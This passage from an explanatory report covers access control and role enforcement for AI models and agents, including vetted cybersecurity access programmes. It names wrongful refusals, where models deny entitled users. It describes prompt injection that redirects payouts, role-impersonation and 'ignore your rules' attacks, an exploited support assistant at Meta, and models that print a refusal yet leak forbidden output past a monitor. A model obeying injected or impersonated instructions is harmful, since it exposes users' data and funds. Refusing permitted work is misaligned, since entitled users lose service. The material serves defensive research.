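Anthropic's equivalent is the workspace. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, every request runs in exactly one workspace and reaches only that workspace's resources, and a workspace can't exceed the organisation's spending and rate limits. Some of its limits are weaker than the role names suggest. A "Limited Developer" can't download files from Anthropic's website, but can create a key and use the API, where that restriction doesn't apply. Older keys with no owner also keep working after the person who made them has left.

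### Filters, model versions and tools

Even if the service has correctly worked out that Boris is allowed more help than Ana, it still needs a way to make the model behave differently for him.

Changing a filter is the easiest method, because the company alters one setting for one account and can reverse it within minutes. But the model's trained refusals stay in place, so Boris may go through vetting and still not get his exploit. If nobody resets the filter when his contract ends, he keeps the extra access, and that failure is harder to notice because no error appears.

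A different model version, such as one trained for security work, can change the trained refusals themselves. But the company has to train, test and host a second model, and repeat the tests whenever it updates either one. A mistake is also more serious. If a stolen key or an error in model selection lets Ana reach that version, she gets everything its training permits, unless the company filters that version too.

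Tools determine which actions the model can take, but not what it can write. Without a tool for running code, the model can't attack a server itself, but it can still write an exploit for Ana to run. Withholding tools therefore does little to stop a skilled attacker, and it prevents hacking tests that require tools. Providing tools safely means building and maintaining a sealed environment. For Boris, it makes sense to relax a filter first, and to add a tool or a separate model only if his work requires one.

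### Why a claimed role proves nothing

Every step in the request path depends on records that the caller can't edit. The caller writes the prompt, so a role claimed there isn't evidence that the caller has it, even when the model has been trained to recognise roles. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) applies this to programs built on language models, requiring that the policy come from settings the operator wrote and that no part of it come from a model's output, even indirectly.

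A service that doesn't check a caller's claims can give strangers access to other people's accounts, as happened at Meta in May 2026. Meta's AI support assistant helped people who had lost access to their Instagram accounts. SecurityWeek reported that attackers asked it to link their own email address to somebody else's account, then reset the password. In Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the company said that the assistant had worked properly, but that a bug in separate code meant the system didn't check whether the email address matched the one on the account. The attackers could then log in wherever the owner hadn't set up two-factor authentication. Meta said that at most 20,225 people were affected, since some of the resets may have come from the real owners. Ordinary code could have stopped the attack by comparing the two email addresses,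 without a language model.

### Agents and the confused deputy

Meta's assistant could trigger a reset link for an account that the attacker had no right to access. A program is called a "confused deputy" when a caller induces it to use rights that the caller lacks. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, although the user didn't, so it overwrote the billing records.

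*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let Priv(X) be the set of pairs (o, r) for which X has right r over object o. A deputy D is confused by a user U when

(o, r) ∉ Priv(U), (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), and D exercises (o, r) as a consequence of a request from U.

The problem matters more for language models now that they work as agents, programs that plan a task, call tools and sometimes delegate part of the work to other agents. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an office agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access to the personnel database but the employee doesn't, so the agent should answer using the employee's permissions rather than its own.

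The usual remedy is to require that both the agent and the user have permission. *Who's Driving* (2026) presents a design in which a tool call goes ahead only if both sets of policies allow it. The agent therefore has only the privileges it shares with the user, Priv(agent) ∩ Priv(user), so the salary request fails.

Even this gives an agent too much for most tasks. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes a narrower grant for each task, which limits the purpose, the operations, the kinds of data, where the data may go and how many times agents may delegate further. An agent that delegates part of its work may narrow the grant but never widen it. Suppose Boris's privileges, Priv(Boris), let him read a client's files, scan its server and send mail. He asks an agent to report on the server and grants it G₁ = {read files, scan server}. That agent grants a second one G₂ = {read files}. Because G₂ ⊆ G₁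 ⊆ Priv(Boris), no agent in the chain has more privileges than Boris. If the agents don't check these limits, the second one can get the server scanned by asking an agent with more privileges to do it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

Neither remedy is enough when the instruction comes from something the agent reads. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to read the shop's mail and manage its payouts, and hidden text in one email tells the agent to redirect the payouts to a new account. Both the owner and the agent may change payouts, so the intersection of their permissions allows the change. The email's author has no such right, but no system checked that person's permissions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using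 AI Agents*, therefore treat such hidden instructions as a way around authorisation and argue that the decision should be made at each tool call.

Three common toolkits for building agents control which tools an agent has, but by default they don't check the values in a call, such as the account that will receive the money. Mellafe Zuvic found this by examining the toolkits' public code: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's kit for payments. In a demonstration with a mock shop, LangChain changed the payout account to an attacker's. ScopeGate, a checking program that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked the same call because the account wasn't on the shop's verified list.

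The ScopeGate check blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from another model that was given the reason for each refusal and adapted. It also let through all ten legitimate calls in one set of tests, which is weak evidence that such a check would not block ordinary work. The person who built the check also designed the tests. There is stronger evidence that such a check is needed. In a related test of 27 models, cheap models attempted the unauthorised action about 60% of the time on average, and the strongest models did so 19% of the time.

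OpenAI offers a check of this kind for agents that staff build in ChatGPT. A constraint might let an agent send mail only to addresses at one company. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the person building the agent describes the restriction in ordinary language, the software generates a rule, and the person reviews it. If a model writes that rule, Mellafe Zuvic's standard would forbid it, and protection would then depend on the person's review. The constraints also limit only what the agent can ask a connected program to do, not what data the program returns.

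### Agents that many people share

Limiting an agent to actions that its user is also permitted to take assumes that it has one user, but an agent in a team's chat channel may have twenty. OpenAI lets an agent's builder either have each person log in with their own account or give the agent a shared one. In Slack, a workplace chat service, agents generally use shared accounts because, according to OpenAI, Slack can't pause the work while each person logs in. OpenAI warns that if the builder connects a personal account, anyone who can use the agent may be able to read data and take actions as the builder.

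Anthropic deliberately adopted shared access. According to its *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, its model Claude works in Slack channels through its own accounts, and administrators decide what it can reach from each channel. If the channel's settings allow it, a member who has no access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it. Anthropic argues that agents now act long after the person who asked has logged off, and that when several people direct one agent, no one person's permissions are the right ones to use.

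This arrangement meets the formal definition of a confused deputy, but the definition ignores whether anyone meant the deputy to serve that caller. It therefore also covers a bank clerk, who uses rights that the customer lacks, and a language model service, which reads its weights to answer Ana. The practical question is whether the administrator who set up the channel considered everyone in it, including people who join later.

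Administrators can avoid the problem by giving the agent only the permissions that every channel member has. But then one outside contractor in the channel can make the agent almost useless for everyone else. Anthropic, which sells Claude, reports that the teams that benefit most give it generous access from the start, the opposite of least privilege. The company also plans an optional check that both the channel's settings and the member's own permissions allow an action.

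Permissions are also harder to withdraw from agents. A change of role may not take effect for half an hour, and in that time a person will probably send a few more requests at most, while an agent can make hundreds of calls. Other agents it has started may also keep running after somebody shuts it down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore requires a withdrawn permission to interrupt work in progress. The design in *Who's Driving* does this by checking on every request that the user's delegation to the agent still stands.

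## Can the model itself enforce roles?

The checks described so far run outside the model. They work well when a permission concerns something a computer can look up, such as a model name or account number, and less well when it concerns what an answer reveals. Suppose the shop that hired Emil trains one model on its product manuals and payroll records, and lets all its staff use it. Emil asks which department would save the most money by losing one person. The answer depends on salaries but doesn't have to include them, so a filter that searches for salary figures would let it through. If the model were given Emil's role and could detect that the answer depends on salaries, it might refuse.

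A model that enforces roles can make two kinds of mistake. Its leak rate is the share of unauthorised requests that it answers, and its wrongful refusal rate is the share of authorised requests that it refuses. Neither rate means much without the other, because a model can bring its leak rate to zero by refusing every request, or its wrongful refusal rate to zero by answering every request.

### Training a model to recognise roles

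Almheiri and colleagues' models receive the role as a line of text before the request. The researchers invented two organisations with 20 roles each, one in which a chief executive supervises the other 19 people directly and one with four managers between the chief executive and the remaining staff. They took requests from Dolly, a public collection of instructions that they sorted into clusters and assigned to roles, and from a synthetic set written by GPT-4.1 mini. Each version of the data had 6,000 training examples and 1,000 test requests.

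The researchers compared three designs. The first used small classifiers of the BERT type, which label text instead of writing it. The second trained language models with three to eight billion parameters to reply only "true" or "false" to the question of access. The third trained the same models to write either the answer or a refusal. These are the most accurate models of each design:

| Design | Requests | Model | Accuracy | Leak rate | Wrongful refusals |
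|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-type classifier | Dolly | ModernBERT Large | 90.0% | 18.9% | 4.7% |
| Language model as classifier | Dolly | Llama 3.2 3B | 88.8% | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| Language model writing the answer | Dolly | Llama 3.2 3B | 79.7% | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| BERT-type classifier | synthetic | ModernBERT Base | 85.6% | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| Language model as classifier | synthetic | Llama 3.1 8B | 89.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% |
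| Language model writing the answer | synthetic | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.3% | 30.0% | 5.5% |

The classifier with 90% accuracy still let through almost one in five unauthorised requests. The accuracies also somewhat overstate performance. They fit the two error rates only if about 62% of the test requests were authorised, although the paper describes an even split, and a larger share of authorised requests raises accuracy because the models were much better at granting access than at denying it. Results also varied widely between runs. For Llama 3.1 8B on the synthetic requests, the leak rate was 25.2%, with a standard deviation of 24.1 points.

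Most of the leaks went to insiders. Nearly all the models rejected almost every request from a role that didn't exist in the organisation. When the role was real but lacked the permission, ModernBERT Large rejected 81% of the Dolly requests and Llama 3.1 8B rejected 75% of the synthetic ones. The researchers also corrupted roles, for example by writing "1..2" for "1.2". A database would find no such role and deny every request, but the two models rejected only 49% and 32%.

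Callers can also lie about their role. The researchers put phrases such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this" in front of forbidden requests. Llama 3.2 3B, trained as a classifier, handled 70% of these correctly, and 87% after training on similar lies. It refused topics that were forbidden to everyone, such as weapons, more than 99% of the time. Refusing a topic to everyone seems much easier to learn than refusing it only to some people.

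In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues add to each query a subtle pattern that depends on who the user is, and train the model to release sensitive information only when the pattern marks an authorised user. A caller then can't claim a role just by typing its name, as long as nobody learns to reproduce the pattern.

Adding the role did not make the answers worse. GPT-4.1 mini rated their correctness at 3.93 out of 5 with roles and 3.90 without. But Almheiri and colleagues did not test adding or changing roles after training. To make such a change, the company might have to retrain the model and measure its errors again, whereas an administrator would otherwise just add a pair to a list.

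### Permissions that ordinary code can check

Whether a free-text answer exceeds a role is often debatable, so Klisura and colleagues used database queries instead. A user asks a question in English, and the model writes it as a query in SQL, the standard database language. The query names the tables and columns it needs. The model should return the query if the user's role covers all of them, and refuse otherwise. A short program can therefore label every case with the correct response.

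The researchers added permissions to two public collections, Spider and BIRD. They gave each database four roles, ranging from one that could read everything to one that could read only a few harmless tables. This produced about 19,600 test cases from 153 Spider databases and 35,800 from 80 BIRD databases, which are larger and have longer policies.

The researchers tested three arrangements. In the first, the direct one, a model read the policy and either wrote the query or refused. In the second, one model wrote the query without considering permissions, and GPT-4o-mini then checked it against the policy. In the third, they fine-tuned a model on Spider examples with permissions attached.

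The table gives two error rates, calculated from the paper's recall and precision. "Leaked" is the leak rate. "Mistaken" is the share of refusals that should have been answers. This differs from the wrongful refusal rate, which is a share of authorised requests. None of the prompts included worked examples.

| Model and arrangement | Spider: leaked | Spider: mistaken | BIRD: leaked | BIRD: mistaken |
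|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 29% | 9% | 24% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B), direct | 8% | 24% | 6% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 42% | 7% | 17% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B, direct | 44% | 36% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini, checked | 14% | 11% | 5% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B), checked | 13% | 10% | 5% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checked | 12% | 13% | 7% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B, checked | 16% | 9% | 13% | 23% |
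| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 8% | 16% | 25% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 7% | 6% | 19% | 44% |

On BIRD, checking reduced both leaks and mistaken refusals for every model. On Spider, it reduced both only for Mistral 7B. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B leaked much less with the check, but a slightly larger share of their refusals were mistaken. DeepSeek-R1 leaked more, while the share of its refusals that were mistaken fell from 24% to 10%. The results also depended on which model did the checking. When Mistral 7B checked its own queries on Spider, it leaked only 4%, but half of its refusals were mistaken.

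Fine-tuning gave the best result on Spider, and Mistral 7B also wrote correct queries for 76% of the requests it rightly allowed. The fine-tuning transferred poorly to BIRD, where the leak rate rose from 7% to 19% and the share of mistaken refusals from 6% to 44%. A company that fine-tunes a model on one department's permissions should therefore test it again before using it in another department.

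GPT-4o-mini was also less accurate at checking its own queries on BIRD when policies were longer. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fell from 0.90 with policies of about 2,700 characters to 0.69 with policies of about 22,700. An F1 of 1 means that every refusal is right and none is missing. The paper's leak rates for this test contradict its recall figures, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from leaks.

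Smaller models occasionally wrote "Access Denied" and then supplied the forbidden query in the same reply. A monitor that checked only for the refusal phrase would count such a reply as a success.

Klisura and colleagues also used OrgAccess, a 2025 synthetic benchmark of workplace permissions. A model reads someone's permissions and a request, then decides whether to grant full access, partial access or none. GPT-4o-mini's average F1 over the three decisions was 0.29 on the easiest cases and 0.20 on the hardest. Adding a second step that checked the decision against fixed rules raised these scores to 0.38 and 0.25. Without this check, the model had an F1 of zero for full access on the hardest cases, so it failed to grant full access to people who were entitled to it.

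The database experiment is a clean test of how well models follow permissions, but nobody needs a model to enforce them there, because the program that labelled the test cases or the database itself could do the checking. A model's judgement is more useful for Emil's question about departments, which no list of tables can answer, but the researchers would have no exact labels to measure that judgement against.

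### Changing the model's internal state

Instead of describing the role in words, a service can change the model's activations while it computes an answer. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, gave two models the same questions and documents, varied the stated permissions of the user, and recorded how the activations changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 activations at each layer, just 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation in these changes.

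PERMIT uses this structure to steer the answer. Let h be the list of activations at one layer, and let R be a matrix that picks out the few directions that matter for permissions, so that z = R · h. For each permission level k, the researchers train a small matrix W_k and a list of numbers b_k. During an answer, the service replaces h with

h′ = h + α · Rᵀ · (W_k · z + b_k − z)

The term in brackets is the change that level k requires, and Rᵀ converts it back into a change in the full list of activations. The rest of h does not change, so the model should keep its general abilities. The number α sets the strength of the change. Values around 0.5 worked best, and higher values removed permitted information as well as forbidden information. A second, gated version shrinks each direction by a learned amount instead of shifting it.

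The researchers tested this on MedicalSys, a set of about 16,000 hospital documents for four roles: medical staff, accountants, logistics staff and personnel managers. They gave each role four permission levels, with about 3,000 questions per level. The documents in the prompt could contain facts the user was not allowed to see, which the model had to leave out of its answers. The comparison included a model with no access control, the same model with permission rules in its system prompt, and ControlNet, an earlier method that also acts on activations. "Missing" is the share of permitted facts that the answers left out.

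| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: leaked | Llama 3.1 8B: missing | Qwen2.5-7B: leaked | Qwen2.5-7B: missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 96.8% | 19.3% | 97.0% | 29.1% |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 22.5% | 42.2% | 48.2% |
| ControlNet | 1.0% | 41.6% | 17.7% | 45.0% |
| PERMIT, standard | 0.0% | 19.0% | 2.5% | 21.8% |
| PERMIT, gated | 0.1% | 19.5% | 11.0% | 33.8% |

The standard version almost eliminated leaks without losing more permitted facts than the uncontrolled model did. Its F1, which here measures the facts in the answers, was 21 points higher than ControlNet's on Llama and 19 points higher on Qwen. Its F1 was also 27 points higher than with rules in the prompt on Qwen, but about the same on Llama (0.828 against 0.832), where its only clear advantage was fewer leaks.

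PERMIT also reduced leaks when users told Llama to ignore its rules or to pretend they were administrators. Llama leaked in 14.0% of these cases with rules in the prompt, 7.8% with ControlNet and 1.0% with standard PERMIT. One reason may be that the service chooses W_k and b_k from its own records, so nothing the user types can change which ones apply. The user's text still affects h, though, and the model still has access to the forbidden facts. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and present the method as an addition to existing access control.

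In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers had tried a version that needs no training. The method averages a model's activations for each of five company departments and uses the averages as reference points. The model answers normally if a request's activations are close to the point for the user's own department, and refuses if they are very far away. In between, the method pushes the activations towards the user's department and away from the others.

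With this method, people who impersonated a more privileged role succeeded 8% to 10% of the time on three models with seven to eight billion parameters, compared with 28% to 31% when the system prompt stated the rules. Ordinary violations were below 1%, but the researchers measured these by counting restricted terms, which would miss a paraphrased secret. On Gemma 7B, the method also lowered the score for meeting legitimate requests, from 0.81 with rules in the prompt to 0.75.

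### Separate adapters for separate data

In every design so far, the model has access to the secret and must withhold it. Adapters make it possible to answer Emil with a model that never learned the secret.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a company trains while leaving the original model unchanged. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices, B · A, to a large weight matrix W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The company can therefore store many adapters and switch between them for each request.

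*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) divided a model's knowledge among such adapters and combined them when a request arrived. This lets a company control who can draw on which data. It also makes deletion easier, because a company that must remove some documents only has to deal with the adapter trained on them.

Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, worked out what this arrangement guarantees. They divide the data into domains, where every record in a domain requires the same permission. Let D_s be the data in domain s, and let Δ_s be an adapter trained only on D_s. If user u may see the set of domains S_u, the service answers the user's question q with

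answer = F(q, W, {Δ_s : s ∈ S_u})

where W now stands for all the original weights. Suppose S_Emil = {manuals}. The payroll data affected only Δ_payroll, which doesn't appear in the formula, so no wording of q can extract a salary record. Emil may still get an estimate based on the model's general knowledge of shop wages. A role-aware model trained on everything computes F(q, role, W′) instead, where the payroll data helped to shape W′, so the records can affect any answer and only the model's training keeps them out. Adapters also make it easy to change permissions, since an administrator who gives Emil access to payroll only has to add it to S_Emil.

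The guarantee depends on several conditions. The service must identify Emil correctly and keep S_Emil out of his reach. Somebody must sort the records properly, because a salary table filed among the manuals would go into the wrong adapter. The original model must not already contain the secret, and the service must not paste payroll documents into the prompt, the situation PERMIT addresses.

Software can also select the wrong adapter, so Jayaraman and colleagues propose an audit. The auditor logs in as a user with access to one domain and asks questions about it, then asks the same questions as a user with access only to another domain. If the separation works, the first set of answers should be clearly better. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the researchers divided into ten domains, accuracy differed by about 50 percentage points. The difference was very small on medical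 questions that they had divided artificially, because the domains covered much the same material.

A more sensitive test measures whether an auditor who holds samples of the training data can tell which domain's adapter is active. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfectly telling the adapters apart. With one domain active, most scores were above 0.95, though several attacks scored lower on the artificial domains.

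Many people need access to more than one domain. Jayaraman and colleagues tried running several adapters at once, merging them into one, and training a new adapter on the combined data. For Llama 3.1 8B with two SimpleQA domains, the accuracy gap between permitted and forbidden adapters was 20 points with both adapters running, 18 with a merged adapter and 59 with a new one. The first two gaps were small because the adapters interfered with each other and gave authorised users worse answers, not because information leaked. Training a new adapter avoids this but takes more compute. Ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations, although the researchers expect a real organisation to need far fewer.

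Later work has not removed this drawback. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) tested whether adapters interfere with one another because they change the weights in similar directions. A merging method that took account of direction did no better than plain averaging. However, the merged Llama models scored only about 0.5% on SimpleQA and the merged Mistral models about 1.2%, which is too low to show much difference between methods.

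Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, who report scores between about 0.61 and 0.65, also interpret the auditor's test in the opposite way. They treat any score above 0.5 as a privacy weakness, because it shows that an adapter leaves a recognisable trace of its data. The interpretation by Jayaraman and colleagues makes more sense for access control. Emil's adapter for manuals should show traces of the manuals when it is active, because he may read them, but traces of payroll would be a breach. The privacy concern applies when someone can query an adapter without being entitled to see the individual records behind it.

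A company could also train a separate model for each access level, but Segal, Shabtai and Elovici point out that each model would learn from only part of the company's data and might not be very useful. *AC-LoRA* keeps an adapter for each restricted dataset and chooses among them based on the user's permissions and how closely each dataset matches the question.

All of these methods protect data that a company adds to an existing model. They don't restrict abilities the model already has, so they wouldn't stop Ana from getting an exploit if the original model can write one. AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a way to build the divisions during the original training. Advanced virology knowledge, for example, would go into a module that the company switches on for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and leaves out for everyone else. The aim is to approximate several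 models trained on separately filtered data with only one training run. Someone still has to decide which knowledge belongs in a module, and this is harder for hacking than for payroll because hacking knowledge is also useful for ordinary programming.

### Ranking messages

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 to rank message labels, an approach they called the "instruction hierarchy". The training examples taught the model to follow lower-ranked text that was compatible with the higher-ranked instructions, and to respond as if conflicting text weren't there. The ranking of labels in OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* follows the same idea.

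This training helps when the caller can write only user messages. Suppose the shop's application looks up Emil's account and writes in a developer message that the caller is a contractor. If Emil then types that he is the chief executive, a well-trained model should follow the developer message. But the label shows only which slot the text arrived in. If Ana uses her own API account to put a false claim about her profession in a developer message, a model that ranks messages perfectly will give the claim more weight than it would in a user message, so better training makes the lie more effective.

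Small models don't follow the labels reliably, even when the labels are accurate. Impersonation succeeded 28% to 31% of the time in tests where the system prompt stated the rules and the attacker only claimed a different role. Those models had seven to eight billion parameters, and larger ones may do better, but even a model that always followed the labels couldn't tell who wrote the text under them.

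### A hundred tries

Suppose the company removes its hacking filter and relies on a role-aware model to answer Boris and refuse Ana. Suppose also that the model is better than most of those above and leaks only 2% of the time. If Ana tries once, she will probably fail. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

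For p = 0.02 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. Ana therefore has an 87% chance of getting at least one exploit, and one may be all she needs. Her chance passes 50% on the 35th try. At a leak rate of 1%, her chance over 100 tries would be 63%, and at 0.1% it would be 10%. To keep her chance below 1%, the model could leak no more than about once in 10,000 tries.

The formula makes a strong assumption that each attempt is independent. Services can set a model to always give the same answer to the same text, and then repeating a refused request gains nothing. A 2% leak rate might also mean that 2% of questions always leak and the others never do. Ana's chance would then be 2% if she asked one question a hundred times, but about 87% if she asked a hundred different questions chosen at random. In practice she would change her wording after each refusal and keep whatever seemed to work, which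 could make her chances better than the formula suggests. The formula also applies to a hundred strangers who try once each.

A model can get a perfect test score and still leak. If it leaks nothing in 1,000 independent test requests, its true leak rate could be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone with 100 tries would have a 26% chance of getting at least one leak. PERMIT's 0.0% on Llama is a very good result, but it doesn't show that the model can't leak.

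The models in these role experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, apart from GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024. Today's strongest models probably make fewer mistakes, so the scores above are a poor guide to their exact error rates. But if a model makes any mistakes at all, an attacker's chance of getting through at least once grows with the number of tries, and the operator of a public service can't assume that attackers will stop after a hundred tries.

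Wrongful refusals are also easier to recover from than leaks. If the model wrongly refuses Boris, he can rephrase his request or ask for help, but the company can't take an exploit back from Ana. This is a reason to accept more wrongful refusals than leaks, up to the point where authorised people stop using the service. Where possible, though, the company should not depend on the model's refusal at all. If the shop keeps its payroll records in a separate adapter and checks Emil's role before loading it, it doesn't matter how many times he asks. The model's judgement can then handle the cases this separation doesn't cover, while limits on repeated attempts keep n small.

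## How do vetted users get fewer restrictions?

Boris has permission p2, the relaxed hacking filter, because somebody checked that he works in security. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic turned such checks into formal programmes with tiers, evidence requirements and waiting times. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) argues that the wording of a request doesn't reveal whether the sender means to repair code or attack it, so the company checks the person instead.

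### Anthropic's programme

At first, Anthropic picked the users itself. In April 2026 it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access for defensive work to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those with access. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it held back a general release because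 no AI developer it knew of had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

Anyone with a paid account can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, so it can help security firms that a hand-picked list would leave out. The programme used to offer one level of access to the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic rewrote the rules in October 2026, and the programme now has three tiers and includes the stronger Mythos models. All three tiers cover the same models, so a higher tier changes only what the safeguards allow.

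| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | individuals and organisations | organisations | organisations |
| Maximum users | none by default | 75 | 25 |
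| Target time for a decision | two days | two weeks | none |

No tier allows mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails), physical damage, extortion or election interference. Anthropic also bans any request with stated malicious intent, but this rule doesn't stop people who leave their intent unstated.

Higher tiers require more evidence. For Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs one item from a short list, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. A company's own red team, which attacks its employer's systems with permission to test the defences,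 must document the company's security programme, name the team's lead, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs certified testers, public research or a redacted test report. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and list what they can't do with Red Team Access.

If Boris works alone, he can get Defense Access, which lets him check whether a reported flaw is real, but the tier that covers writing exploits isn't open to individuals. He could register a firm, but if it had no accreditation or CVE credit, it would need to be at least a year old and employ at least two certified testers, so a one-person firm wouldn't qualify. These rules favour people who can prove they have done the work before. They exclude honest newcomers and don't screen out dishonest employees at established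 firms.

The caps limit how many people can get access through one approval. Suppose each user has a one in 1,000 chance per year of misusing the access or losing control of the account. With 75 users, the chance of at least one such case in a year is 1 − 0.999⁷⁵, or about 7%. With 25 users, it is about 2.5%. In the two capped tiers, every administrator of the organisation counts towards the cap, even one who never tests anything. If an organisation exceeds its cap, Anthropic removes the extra access from all its workspaces until it is back within the limit, which can disrupt a team in the middle of a test.

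On most products, approval takes effect only after an administrator assigns it. API customers assign it to a non-default workspace, and large companies on the Enterprise plan assign it to a custom role. Anthropic advises them not to give access to staff who don't do security work. On the smaller Team plan, access covers every user, so a firm can't exclude staff such as its bookkeeper.

### Serving customers

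Approval covers security work on an organisation's own systems. Work for clients needs further approval for each service or product. In a "managed service", the firm's own staff use Claude, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. In a "constrained product", customers use a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for constrained products only at the Defense level, and doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. Boris's firm, which attacks clients' servers at their request, would therefore need Red Team Access and then approval as a managed service.

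Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that someone with direct access to the model can steer it towards harm, whereas someone who can only receive a patch or an alert cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic therefore let all Enterprise customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests repairs. The restriction makes misuse harder, but a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker who has obtained somebody else's code, so the scheme still depends on customers scanning only their own code.

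### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Verified users could do security work that the company's classifiers might otherwise interrupt. Researchers who needed even more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group.

By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with two requests. The first was for a working demonstration of an attack on a published flaw in React, a widely used web programming tool. For an ordinary account, OpenAI's system blocked the request or the model offered a harmless scanner instead. For a vetted user, the same model, GPT-5.5, wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to run it on. The second was to try the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5 declined even for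 the vetted user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained mainly to be more permissive, wrote a program to attack the address and tested it on the practice server.

Nothing in the second request showed who owned the address. The user's status and the choice of model determined the answer, although the attack's legality depended on the owner's consent. Anthropic's Red Team tier has the same gap, because an in-house team's promise that someone approves each test only covers its general practice. An attribute-based rule like the one for Boris would close the gap, but somebody would have to verify the owner's consent for every target.

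In August, OpenAI replaced these levels with two tiers of Daybreak, its set of cybersecurity products. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose models without the system-level safeguards that block security work. Daybreak Red adds models trained to find flaws and write exploits. Individuals can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red.

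The tiers have since become more complicated, because OpenAI decides separately for each new model which tier gets fewer refusals. At the end of November 2026 the main combinations were:

| Model | Ordinary account | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | standard safeguards | fewer refusals | fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | standard safeguards | standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | fewer refusals |
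| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | standard safeguards | standard safeguards | fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | no access | no access | fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | no access | no access | fewer refusals, with separate approval |

A Blue user on a personal account therefore has to choose between the newest models with ordinary safeguards and older ones with fewer refusals. Blue becomes less valuable to that user each time OpenAI releases a stronger model and keeps the standard safeguards on it. Earlier in November, OpenAI told Blue users that it was working to reduce refusals on Astra for them. It has since done so, but only inside organisations that also have Red.

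Users also have to turn on the extra permissions. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a Daybreak toggle is off by default. Programs set the tier in a field of each request. According to OpenAI, requests that left the field empty used to get the highest tier available, but starting with GPT-6.1 Terra they get the standard safeguards. This works like a session in the classical model, where the extra role stays inactive until a task needs it.

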